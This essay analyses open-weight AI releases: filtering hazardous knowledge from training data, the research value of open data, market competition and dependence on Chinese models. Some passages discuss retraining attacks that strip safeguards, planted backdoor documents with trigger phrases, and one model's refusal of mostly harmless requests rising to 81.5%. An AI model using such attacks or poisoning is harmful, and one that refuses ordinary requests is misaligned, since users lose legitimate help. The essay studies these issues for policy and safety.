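In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate module for each sensitive subject. Deleting a module removes most of what the model learned about that subject, about as effectively as filtering the subject out of the training data. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and give approved laboratories access to the complete version. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model to give legitimate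 researchers that knowledge.

| Study | Largest model tested | Subject removed | Retraining needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | Protection withstood up to about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Up to 13 times as much as after a method applied to a finished model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Less than $80 of computing |
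| Glarou and Jaggi | About 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Specialised subjects, including virology | Similar to filtering, in attacks with about 0.5 million tokens |

These amounts are not directly comparable because the studies used different subjects and definitions of recovery. The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Several of the studies found that filtering has a larger effect on bigger models. But a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning, and experiments at this scale can't rule that out.

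### Filtering in major releases

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several of them had published about it in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite the company's own worst-case study of it as evidence that filtering hazardous biology from the training data was ineffective. They think a filter's success may depend on its details, which are hard to compare when developers don't publish them.

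Thinking Machines did not rely on filtering when it released the weights of Inkling, its first model. Ghaffary (2026) reported the release on July 15. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, put the model's size at 975 billion weights and found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, the company trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them. They gave no help with biological, chemical or hacking tasks beyond what existing open models offered. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company justified the release by this small marginal risk and called filtering an active research question.

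### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and may not be able to work out by reasoning. A developer can therefore remove those documents from the training data and leave most of the model's other abilities intact.

Filtering training data seems to work less well on general behaviour than on precise knowledge. Developers who removed toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce abuse or agree to a harmful request.

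Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out of training data because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Checking a program for flaws before release takes nearly the same skill as looking for a way to break in. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems. Deleting hacking guides might remove some specialist tricks, but a model could still learn to find flaws from ordinary code and bug reports. Developers also improve these skills after initial training. Zhipu had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws, and filtering documents would not have prevented that.

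Moonshot's statement that it cut hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore less reassuring than a similar statement about biology would be. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on it, which is little evidence of whether the model could break into a computer.

### Publishing the filtered data but not the list

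A developer may be able to safely publish a filtered dataset but not the list of what was removed, because the list would show an attacker where to find the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents, even though these covered only stand-ins for hazardous subjects. Maiwald and colleagues also withheld their models and the code for retraining them.

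Withholding the list of removed documents helps little if the original collection is public, since anyone can compare it with the filtered version. The filter is sensitive too, because people could use it to find hazardous documents, but the Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release their filtering code. If a developer keeps both the list and the filter secret, the public has to trust its account of what it removed. An independent body could inspect both under conditions, which would provide some accountability without showing the public how to find the hazardous documents.

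### What would justify a release

Thinking Machines does not say what evidence should allow a developer to move from limited access to open weights. For a model with dangerous knowledge filtered out, the most convincing evidence would come from an independent team attacking the full-sized model before release. The team would need specialist data and a realistic budget. Its attack should combine further training with documents supplied at the time of use, since that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

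The developer would then compare the attacked model with the best one people can already download, preferably in trials with novices as well as on written tests. If the attacked model gave no more help with dangerous tasks than the other, a cautious developer could reasonably publish the weights. If it gave more, the developer would need strong evidence that no likely attacker could repeat the team's work, because a single attacker who succeeded could share the altered model with everyone.

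Filtering might pass such a test in biology, at least where hazardous data is scarce, but it is much less likely to pass for hacking. Until a model passes, developers should judge its weights as if an attacker had already removed the safeguards.

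## What training data and code add to the weights

A developer that considers a model's weights safe to publish still has to decide whether to publish the training data and code. Outsiders can do a great deal with the weights alone. Lambert's Harvard lecture lists fourteen open releases that mattered for research, and half of them were open-weight models whose developers withheld other parts. With the weights, researchers can measure what a model does and examine its internals. They need the data, the code or saved checkpoints mainly to find out why the model turned out that way.

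### How a model learns a fact

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the Olmo experiment that the Open Source Initiative gives as its main example of the benefits of open-source AI. The researchers had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, that could not have been in Olmo's earlier training data. They took copies of Olmo saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed the original training from each copy with the passages added. One version of the experiment repeated each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, another used ten rewordings, and a third included each passage only once. The researchers used 1,800 fill-in-the-blank questions to measure, step by step, how much probability the model gave to the right words.

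That probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then fell as training moved on to other text. The forgetting slowed, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The model therefore retains a fact only if the fact appears again before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn so little about obscure subjects, however long they are trained.

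The copy of Olmo saved after 1.5 trillion tokens of training learned no more from each passage than the copy saved after 170 billion, although a model with 7 billion weights learned more than one with 1 billion. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger gains than rewording it, but the model also lost those gains faster. This supports the common practice of removing duplicates from training data.

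Chang and colleagues chose Olmo because its makers had published the checkpoints, the internal state of the training algorithm at each one, and the order in which the model saw its data. With only the final weights, someone could fine-tune the finished model on invented facts, but could not compare stages of training or keep the rest of the training unchanged.

### Memorised text

A model that repeats its training text can infringe copyright or reveal personal information. When an ordinary model produces a sentence from that text, it is hard to tell whether it does so because it saw the sentence many times or because the sentence is easy to guess. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Hubble* by training models in pairs. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added.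 The researchers randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

Models memorised a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once among 100 billion tokens is more likely to be memorised than one that appears once among 500 billion. Models also tended to forget texts that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to use larger training sets and to put sensitive material near the beginning.

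Here too, outsiders could not repeat the measurements with the weights alone, but they would not need the full training data. They would need only the weights and a list of the added texts, with the number of copies of each. They would have to trust that those texts did not also occur elsewhere in the data, and the researchers removed 7,540 matching documents to prevent that.

Hubble's largest training set is a thirtieth the size of the one for Meta's Llama 3, so it offers general lessons but cannot show what a particular commercial model has memorised. *Beyond Frequency* (2025), another study of memorisation, rejected Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models because their makers had not published the data and checkpoints. It also rejected Olmo on the grounds that it lacked checkpoints, although Chang and colleagues had used Olmo's checkpoints the year before. It used Pythia instead, an older family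 of fully open models.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that highlights the phrases in Olmo's answers that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents they appear in. The data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to read through for every answer, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, a program can open the list in the middle, check whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeat with that half. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

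A user who doubts a claim about Seattle's Space Needle can open the web page the tool matched to it and judge how reliable the page is. The tool also matched the line "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story, to fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

OLMoTrace also misses copying that isn't exact. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source.

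This kind of search needs only the model's answer and the full training data, not the weights. A company with a closed model could therefore offer the same service without publishing its data, though users would have to trust that it searched all of it.

### Finding bias and planted flaws

Tests on a model's final weights can reveal a bias or other fault without showing where it came from. Checkpoints from earlier in training can help trace the source. For example, Apertus 1.5 is a pair of fully open models from Swiss public institutions. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the smaller model refused requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless. The refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of post-training to 81.5% by the end, and most of the increase came when the developers trained the model on preferences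 between answers. Someone with only the final weights could have measured the 81.5% but not found which stage was responsible.

The list of training data can also reveal a skew directly. Apertus's audio data, for example, leans towards parliamentary and political speech.

Inspecting the training data does not always explain a model's fault. The Apertus models sometimes claim that another organisation made them, especially in less widely used languages. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data and found nothing in it that gave the models another identity. They suspect the cause is text written by other AI models, which can pass on traits even after developers remove every explicit sign of them, in which case reading the data would not reveal the cause.

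A planted flaw could be harder still to find, because somebody has tried to hide it. Suppose an attacker slipped 250 documents into a training set of 3.2 billion. A team that read a million documents at random would have only about a 7.5% chance of seeing any of them. If the team already suspected a particular trigger phrase, it could find every exact copy within seconds. Open data is therefore much more useful for checking a suspected flaw than for discovering an unknown one. None of the studies of Olmo, Hubble or Apertus tested whether outsiders could find a deliberately hidden flaw.

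Code can expose errors too, including errors in the tests. EuroVLM, a model that Xu and colleagues compared with Apertus, scored 15.8% on a test because it often answered in sentences when the scoring program required a single letter. The same answers scored 64.3% with a more tolerant program. The team also dropped a training stage from its larger model because it seemed to harm the model's performance in mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to mismatched settings between two training runs.

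### What publishing the data costs

Most text on the web is under copyright, and American courts have not settled when training on it counts as fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Even where the law allows a developer to train on a text, it might not allow the developer to republish it.

Personal data raises a similar problem. European law gives people the right to have their data corrected or erased, but a developer can't correct or erase copies that others have already downloaded. Removing names may not solve the problem. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chats indirectly revealed the personas behind those chats. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool like theirs makes personal and copyrighted text easier to find.

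Disclosing training data also makes it easier to sue the developer, but this mainly hurts the developer. If the company broke the law, an author whose book it used benefits from finding out, so a government weighing disclosure should not count the lawsuit only as a loss.

Rivals can use published data as well. Datasets that Nvidia published supplied 22.3% of the text in the third stage of training Apertus 1.5. The public gains when several developers can use the same good dataset, unless companies respond by spending less on making datasets.

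### Substitutes for the full data

Under the Open Source AI Definition, a developer that cannot publish its training data can provide a detailed description of it instead. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's advisers suggested several other options.

| Substitute | What outsiders receive | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Data information | A detailed account of the sources, selection and filtering | Check whether a particular text was in the data |
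| Sample | A small part of the real data | Find rare texts or count how often a text appears |
| Synthetic replacement | Artificial text or records that resemble the originals | Study what the model memorised from the originals |
| Gated access | Permission to search or use the data under conditions | Repeat the work if the developer turns them away |
| Public summary | A short list of the main sources and types of data | Rebuild the data or trace an answer |

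A sample of the training data is useful for judging quality but poor for detecting particular texts. If a document appears ten times in the full data, a random 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of containing a copy. Synthetic data can protect patients or customers, but the model that generates it may pass on its own traits to a model trained on it, as Apertus's developers suspect happened to theirs.

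Gated access comes closest to replacing publication. Approved researchers could have done the Olmo experiment or traced answers to their sources on a developer's own machines. But the developer chooses whom to admit and could exclude its critics, so it would be better for an independent body to decide.

### Apertus 1.5

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus 1.5 models on July 24, 2026, according to CSCS (2026), and the technical report followed in October. The two models have 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and accept text, images and audio. The team published the weights, checkpoints, training and evaluation code, post-training data, and the charter of principles that guides the models' behaviour. A public spreadsheet lists each dataset with its version and licence.

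The team does not host all the training data. People have to get third-party datasets from their original providers, so part of the data could become unavailable if a provider withdrew it. The download page for the weights, swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, asks people to accept a usage policy and share their email address and username.

The legal documents include a privacy policy, a statement on transparency and copyright, and a summary of the training content that follows the European Commission's template. Xu and colleagues explicitly make no claim that the statement or the summary satisfies any legal obligation.

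To be able to publish on these terms, the team left out several kinds of material:

- paywalled and other closed sources
- data licensed only for research or non-commercial use, or on condition that derived works carry the same licence
- pages from websites that have told AI crawlers to stay away
- personal information and toxic text, as far as the filters could find them

Under the website rule, if a site opts out this year, the team also drops copies of its pages from earlier years. This removed about 2% of one large collection of web pages with images. In the first version of Apertus, the rule removed more from the English data than from other languages (Hernández-Cano et al., *Apertus*, 2025). The team could not apply the rule to image collections that did not record which page a picture came from.

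The team also tried to stop the models from reciting their training text. It didn't train them to predict certain randomly chosen tokens, so they never practised reproducing a whole passage. For people who want their data removed, swiss-ai promises to update its filters and release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download the new weights every six months but can't make them do so.

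The table gives scores, in per cent, for Apertus and three models of similar size, all with their extended reasoning mode off.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B (fully open) | Olmo 3 7B (fully open) | Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | Qwen3.5 9B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.5 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 83.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.1 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.2 | 77.2 | 47.6 | 87.2 |
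| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 88.3 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 64.6 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 67.9 |

Apertus 8B is roughly level with Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, and well behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on most tests. It is best at following instructions. The larger Apertus model does worse against its peers. It scores 76.5% on general knowledge, compared with 87.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and 89.5% for a Qwen3.5 model with only 27 billion weights.

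These gaps don't show how much performance a model loses when its developers use only publishable data. Olmo 3's training data is also public, yet the model beats Apertus by 26 points in mathematics. The Apertus team gave its larger model only half the additional training it had planned, to free computing time for its next project. Differences in money and method probably explain much of the gap, but these scores don't show how much.

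Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says the model is not meant to compete with private companies' best models. The Canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, which requires only weights that the canton can run itself. The news outlet Bajour also uses Apertus, and its editor values knowing what the newsroom is building on, which requires more than the weights.

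### Reproducible social science

Social scientists can increasingly use language models to sort texts or code interviews. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue that researchers should give heavy weight to whether a finding can be repeated when they choose a model. They recommend starting with small, open models and checking the results on the researcher's own task instead of trusting general test scores. They cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain equations faster than older methods, and 60 of those papers had understated how well the older methods did.

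Reproducibility is a strong argument for open weights. If a sociologist uses a closed model to classify 10,000 newspaper articles, the company may change or retire the model before anyone can check the work. With the same weights, prompts and software, a colleague can repeat the classification. The software matters because the same weights can give slightly different results on different systems. Xu and colleagues avoided mixing two such systems within a set of scores for that reason.

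The argument for open data is narrower. A model may classify the articles well because it saw the correct answers during training, and searching the data is the only sure way to rule that out. In one experiment, the Apertus team left out a 2026 mathematics contest problem because it had found the same problem in a training set. A developer could let social scientists run such searches without publishing all the data.

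### Evidence that would justify the cost

To study how models learn and memorise in general, researchers need a few fully open models, not every developer's data. Anyone who argues that a particular company should publish its data has to identify questions about that company's model and show that researchers cannot answer them using substitutes.

An experiment could test how much access to the training data helps people find a model's faults. Researchers would train models with known faults, such as a planted trigger phrase, a bias against one group, or leaked test questions, and four separate teams would look for them. One team would have only the weights. The others would also have either a description of the data, permission to search it on the developer's machines, or a complete copy. If the team with search access found nearly as many faults as the team with the complete copy, gated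 access would provide most of the benefit of publishing the data with less legal risk. If it missed many faults that the other team found, the case for publication would be much stronger.

To measure how much performance a model loses when it is trained only on publishable data, a developer could train two models with the same code and computing budget and compare their scores. One would learn from everything the developer may lawfully train on, and the other only from the data the developer may also republish. Models the size of Hubble's would be large enough for a first attempt.

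## Whether openness spreads power and reduces dependence

Advocates of open weights argue, on both commercial and democratic grounds, that a few companies can't control AI if anyone can download a capable model. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for more American open models because such models promote competition "through local control and lower costs". There is good evidence for the lower costs, but a customer can pay less and still depend on a handful of companies, so the evidence on control has to be considered separately.

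### Prices

Open weights lower prices mainly by letting companies compete to host the same model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to the models they choose. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. That summer, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

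Prices per token can exaggerate the saving. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, points out that Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but uses a lot of tokens to reach an answer. Running one large set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of only 29%.

Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Better chips and more efficient models probably explain part of the drop. Open models can also become more expensive. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, although its customers could look for another company hosting the same weights.

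### Usage on OpenRouter

According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests that month, ending Google's 51-week lead. Taboga estimates how the share of the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) changed over a longer period.

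| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four developers lost most of their share in six months, but use of their closed models still grew nearly fortyfold over the whole period. Closed models from other companies accounted for some of the other 77% of tokens in July. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts the share of open-weight models at 69.1% of tokens in one snapshot.

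OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in 2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its buyers are developers who want to be able to switch models, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains. Its figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, AI companies' own products such as ChatGPT, and people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. They therefore show what price-conscious developers do when switching is easy, and are a poor guide to what most customers do.

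Token share also overstates how much open models earn. In 2025, open models processed about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens but earned about 4% of the revenue, because closed models cost roughly six times as much. At the same price ratio, even Tunguz's 69.1% of tokens would bring in only about 27% of the revenue. Lower prices did not move all demand to open models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that users tend to choose closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for cheap, high-volume work.

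### Savings that customers did not take

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in use in a given week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a standard test. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. A company that spent $1 million on GPT-4.1 could have bought the same number of tokens from Qwen for $90,000.

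Making every such switch would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 70.6%, by their middle estimate. They applied that percentage to a $35.1 billion market, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other assumptions gave savings between $20 billion and $48 billion.

This estimate is a better measure of how strongly customers preferred closed models than of how much money they wasted. The calculation counts only price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and mention that customers may also care about reliability, legal guarantees or the work of adapting their software to a new model. Customers could also have made some of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. The estimate assumes that prices would have stayed the same, but closed developers would probably have cut theirs if most of their customers were leaving. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open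 Models in the AI Era* (2025) lists Nagle as advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so he may have an interest in the result.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed. That is at most a twentieth of the unrealized savings. The estimate excludes any savings from open models pushing closed developers to lower their prices, which may be larger.

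They conclude that closed developers had real market power in 2025. Market shares on OpenRouter have changed since then, which suggests that this power is weaker where switching is easy. Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### From trying a model to relying on it

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* presents a survey that the research company ran with Mozilla in May 2026. It covered 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

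Open models were less likely to reach production, meaning a working product that people depend on. Among developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Mozilla stresses this 12-point gap, but the difference is smaller across everyone surveyed because more developers use open models. About 40% of all respondents had an open model in production (51% of 79%), and about 45% had a closed one.

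| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who have them in production | 51% | 63% |
| The same, at companies of 2 to 50 people | 53% | 54% |
| The same, at companies of more than 1,000 people | 57% | 73% |

The company-size figures come from the 954 professional developers in the survey. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would use open models in production much more than small ones do. It blames a lack of tools for running and updating the models. The most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure (27%), and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. But large companies may also prefer closed models because they want a supplier they can hold to a contract, and better tools would not change that.

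The survey counts developers and doesn't measure the amount or importance of their work. But it suggests that many people who are free to use open weights still find it easier to rent a model.

### What stays concentrated

Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024) that opening models does not by itself reduce the concentration of power in AI. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and build on models, but say that a few large companies still control computing power, data and the means of reaching customers. They also warn that people apply ideas about openness from free software that do not fit AI, and that powerful companies use those ideas to influence policy.

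Events since then mostly support their argument about computing. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while open models became cheaper and more popular. Taboga concludes that open weights shift profits between parts of the industry without eliminating them.

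An open release can hurt small developers more than large ones. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, around K3's announcement, shares in the Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 6.5%, and those in Alibaba by 0.7%. Taboga attributes the difference to Zhipu and MiniMax selling little besides models, while Alphabet and Alibaba have other businesses that benefit from AI. Other news also moved markets that week, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the figures are only suggestive.

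Agent software is a newer source of concentration. Mozilla argues that changing the software around a model can affect performance more than changing the model itself. Tan and colleagues describe how companies sell cheap subscriptions to coding agents that work only with their own software, while access through a programming interface costs several times more. That software records developers' corrections, error messages and decisions about which code to accept, which are valuable training data. People who run open weights on separate machines produce similar data, but nobody collects it in one place.

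A rival can recover some of this advantage by distilling the leading model, but copied behaviour can break down in long tasks. If the copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original's path at each step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The original may have learned through trial and error to recover from its mistakes, while the copy has seen few examples of recovery. Taboga thinks it is still unclear how long the data advantage will last.

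An essay in the newsletter Interconnects predicts that the leading closed developers will form an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, while open models will create more value in total, shared among many businesses. If that is right, openness will spread income more widely than it spreads control over the most capable systems.

### The two industry letters

Critics outside the AI industry complain that both sides of its debate about openness avoid the question of corporate power. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares two letters from July 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft signed the first, which favoured open weights. In the second, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development of the most advanced AI.

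Scott argues that the letters are compatible. The open-weights letter would make AI easier to build into the whole economy. Slowing the most advanced work under government supervision could make the few companies that do it indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. AI would then be widely used, but control over it would be concentrated at the top.

Scott's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure anyone's power. It may also undervalue competition, since a company that can choose among 16 hosts for a model is in a stronger position than one with a single supplier.

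### American companies and Chinese models

Openness can reduce dependence on one set of companies while increasing dependence on another. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the results on November 20 as a joint report by its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China.

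They found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
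- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.
- Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, sold its Composer 2 coding model under its own name. The model's Moonshot origin became public only after an independent developer identified it.

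Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers. Spending figures can therefore omit this kind of dependence entirely, and customers may not know which model a product uses.

The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also argue that China's government wants other countries to become dependent. They cite its call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

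According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the committees' 12 recommendations call for a national effort to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

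### A model its maker cannot switch off

A downloaded model, however, keeps working whatever its maker does. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb could go on using the copies it already has. The committees also acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. In both respects, an American company depends less on a developer whose weights it has downloaded than on the owner of a closed service.

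The chairmen's stronger point is that access to one open model does not guarantee access to the next. Developers have tightened their licences, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Mozilla found that the length of tasks the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, they could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long after a year, while a model that was no longer updated would not have improved.

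Owning a copy of the weights also does not protect a company from faults already in them. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A company can reduce both risks by designing its software so that the model is easy to replace, as DoorDash had apparently done for most of its uses. Taboga recommends that governments treat a Chinese company's online service differently from weights running on domestic servers, and ordinary business uses differently from sensitive ones.

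A country with no leading AI developer often has to choose between renting an American service and downloading Chinese weights. Mozilla reports that 47 countries restrict foreign processing for critical workloads, and downloaded weights make such rules easier to follow. But the country still needs chips, and Nvidia is the main supplier. It also has few alternatives if Chinese developers stop releasing weights, since seven of the eight most-used open models on OpenRouter come from China.

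### Which parts would have to be open

For open weights to spread power, other companies must be free to host them without the original developer's permission. Licences that require large hosts to negotiate first give some of that power back to the developer. Agent software and the connections between models and tools would also have to be open, so that customers could change models without rebuilding everything around them. Taboga lists saved conversations, permissions and collections of prompts among the things that keep customers from switching. To build the next model themselves, outsiders need the training data and code, including the details of post-training.

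Some of what they need is scarce for reasons that no licence can change.

| What a competitor needs | Could a developer share it by opening it? | What would make it less scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Several developers that publish good models |
| Agent software and tool connections | Yes | Common standards, and settings that customers can take with them |
| Training data and post-training methods | Mostly, within copyright and privacy law | Shared datasets and published recipes |
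| Records of how people use a model | Only in part, because they contain private information | Users who agree to pool their data |
| Chips, electricity and skilled staff | No | More suppliers, public computing and training |
| Customers and their trust | No | Rules that make switching easier, and hosts that offer guarantees |

Open weights remove one expensive obstacle on this list, because a company can compete as a host without first training a model. That spreads power among companies that already have chips and customers, but it does much less for anyone who has neither. This is one reason some people want public money to pay for running open models.

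### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful missing figures are revenue and profit for each part of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to models and finished products. They would have to cover corporate contracts, chat subscriptions, models that companies run themselves, and marketplaces like OpenRouter. If openness is spreading power, the largest companies' share of the industry's total profits should fall. If their share falls for models but rises for chips or cloud computing, Widder and colleagues are right.

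DeepSeek's August price rise offers a more direct test. Figures for each host would show whether customers moved to other companies serving the same weights, and whether those companies kept their prices down. If both happened, open weights limited what DeepSeek could charge. Nagle and Yue could not study such moves because their data did not break down traffic by host.

Researchers could also compare the prices of closed models before and after an equally good open model appears. Prices should fall faster for tasks where customers have an open alternative than for tasks where they do not.

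To measure dependence between countries, governments would need to know which models companies use and how quickly they could replace them. A bill of materials would list the models. To estimate how long replacement takes, companies could switch a sample of their systems to another model and record the time, the cost and any loss of quality. The six months for DoorDash is only an estimate for one system, and nobody knows how many other companies have a similar system.

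## How companies and governments make the choice

Airbnb and DoorDash can choose among existing models, but they have no say in which ones developers publish. The developer usually decides alone, after an internal review against standards it wrote itself. Governments impose requirements on some releases and encourage others, but none of the European Union, the United States and China has a general ban on publishing weights.

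### Two company frameworks

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework both require staff to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, but they differ in what happens when a model has one.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI that improves itself | Biology and chemistry, hacking |
| If the model reaches "High" | Release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk enough | Keep it in-house until the risk falls to "moderate" |
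| If it reaches "Critical" | Add safeguards during development too | Stop development |
| If rivals' models are as dangerous | The company may relax its requirements | The company counts only the help its model adds |

OpenAI's rule depends heavily on the form of release. A "High" model with open weights would need safeguards that survive retraining, and nobody has demonstrated such safeguards against use in hacking. Under Meta's simpler rule, a "High" model stays inside the company however Meta had planned to offer it. Both companies compare their models with what is already available, so neither framework rules out the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

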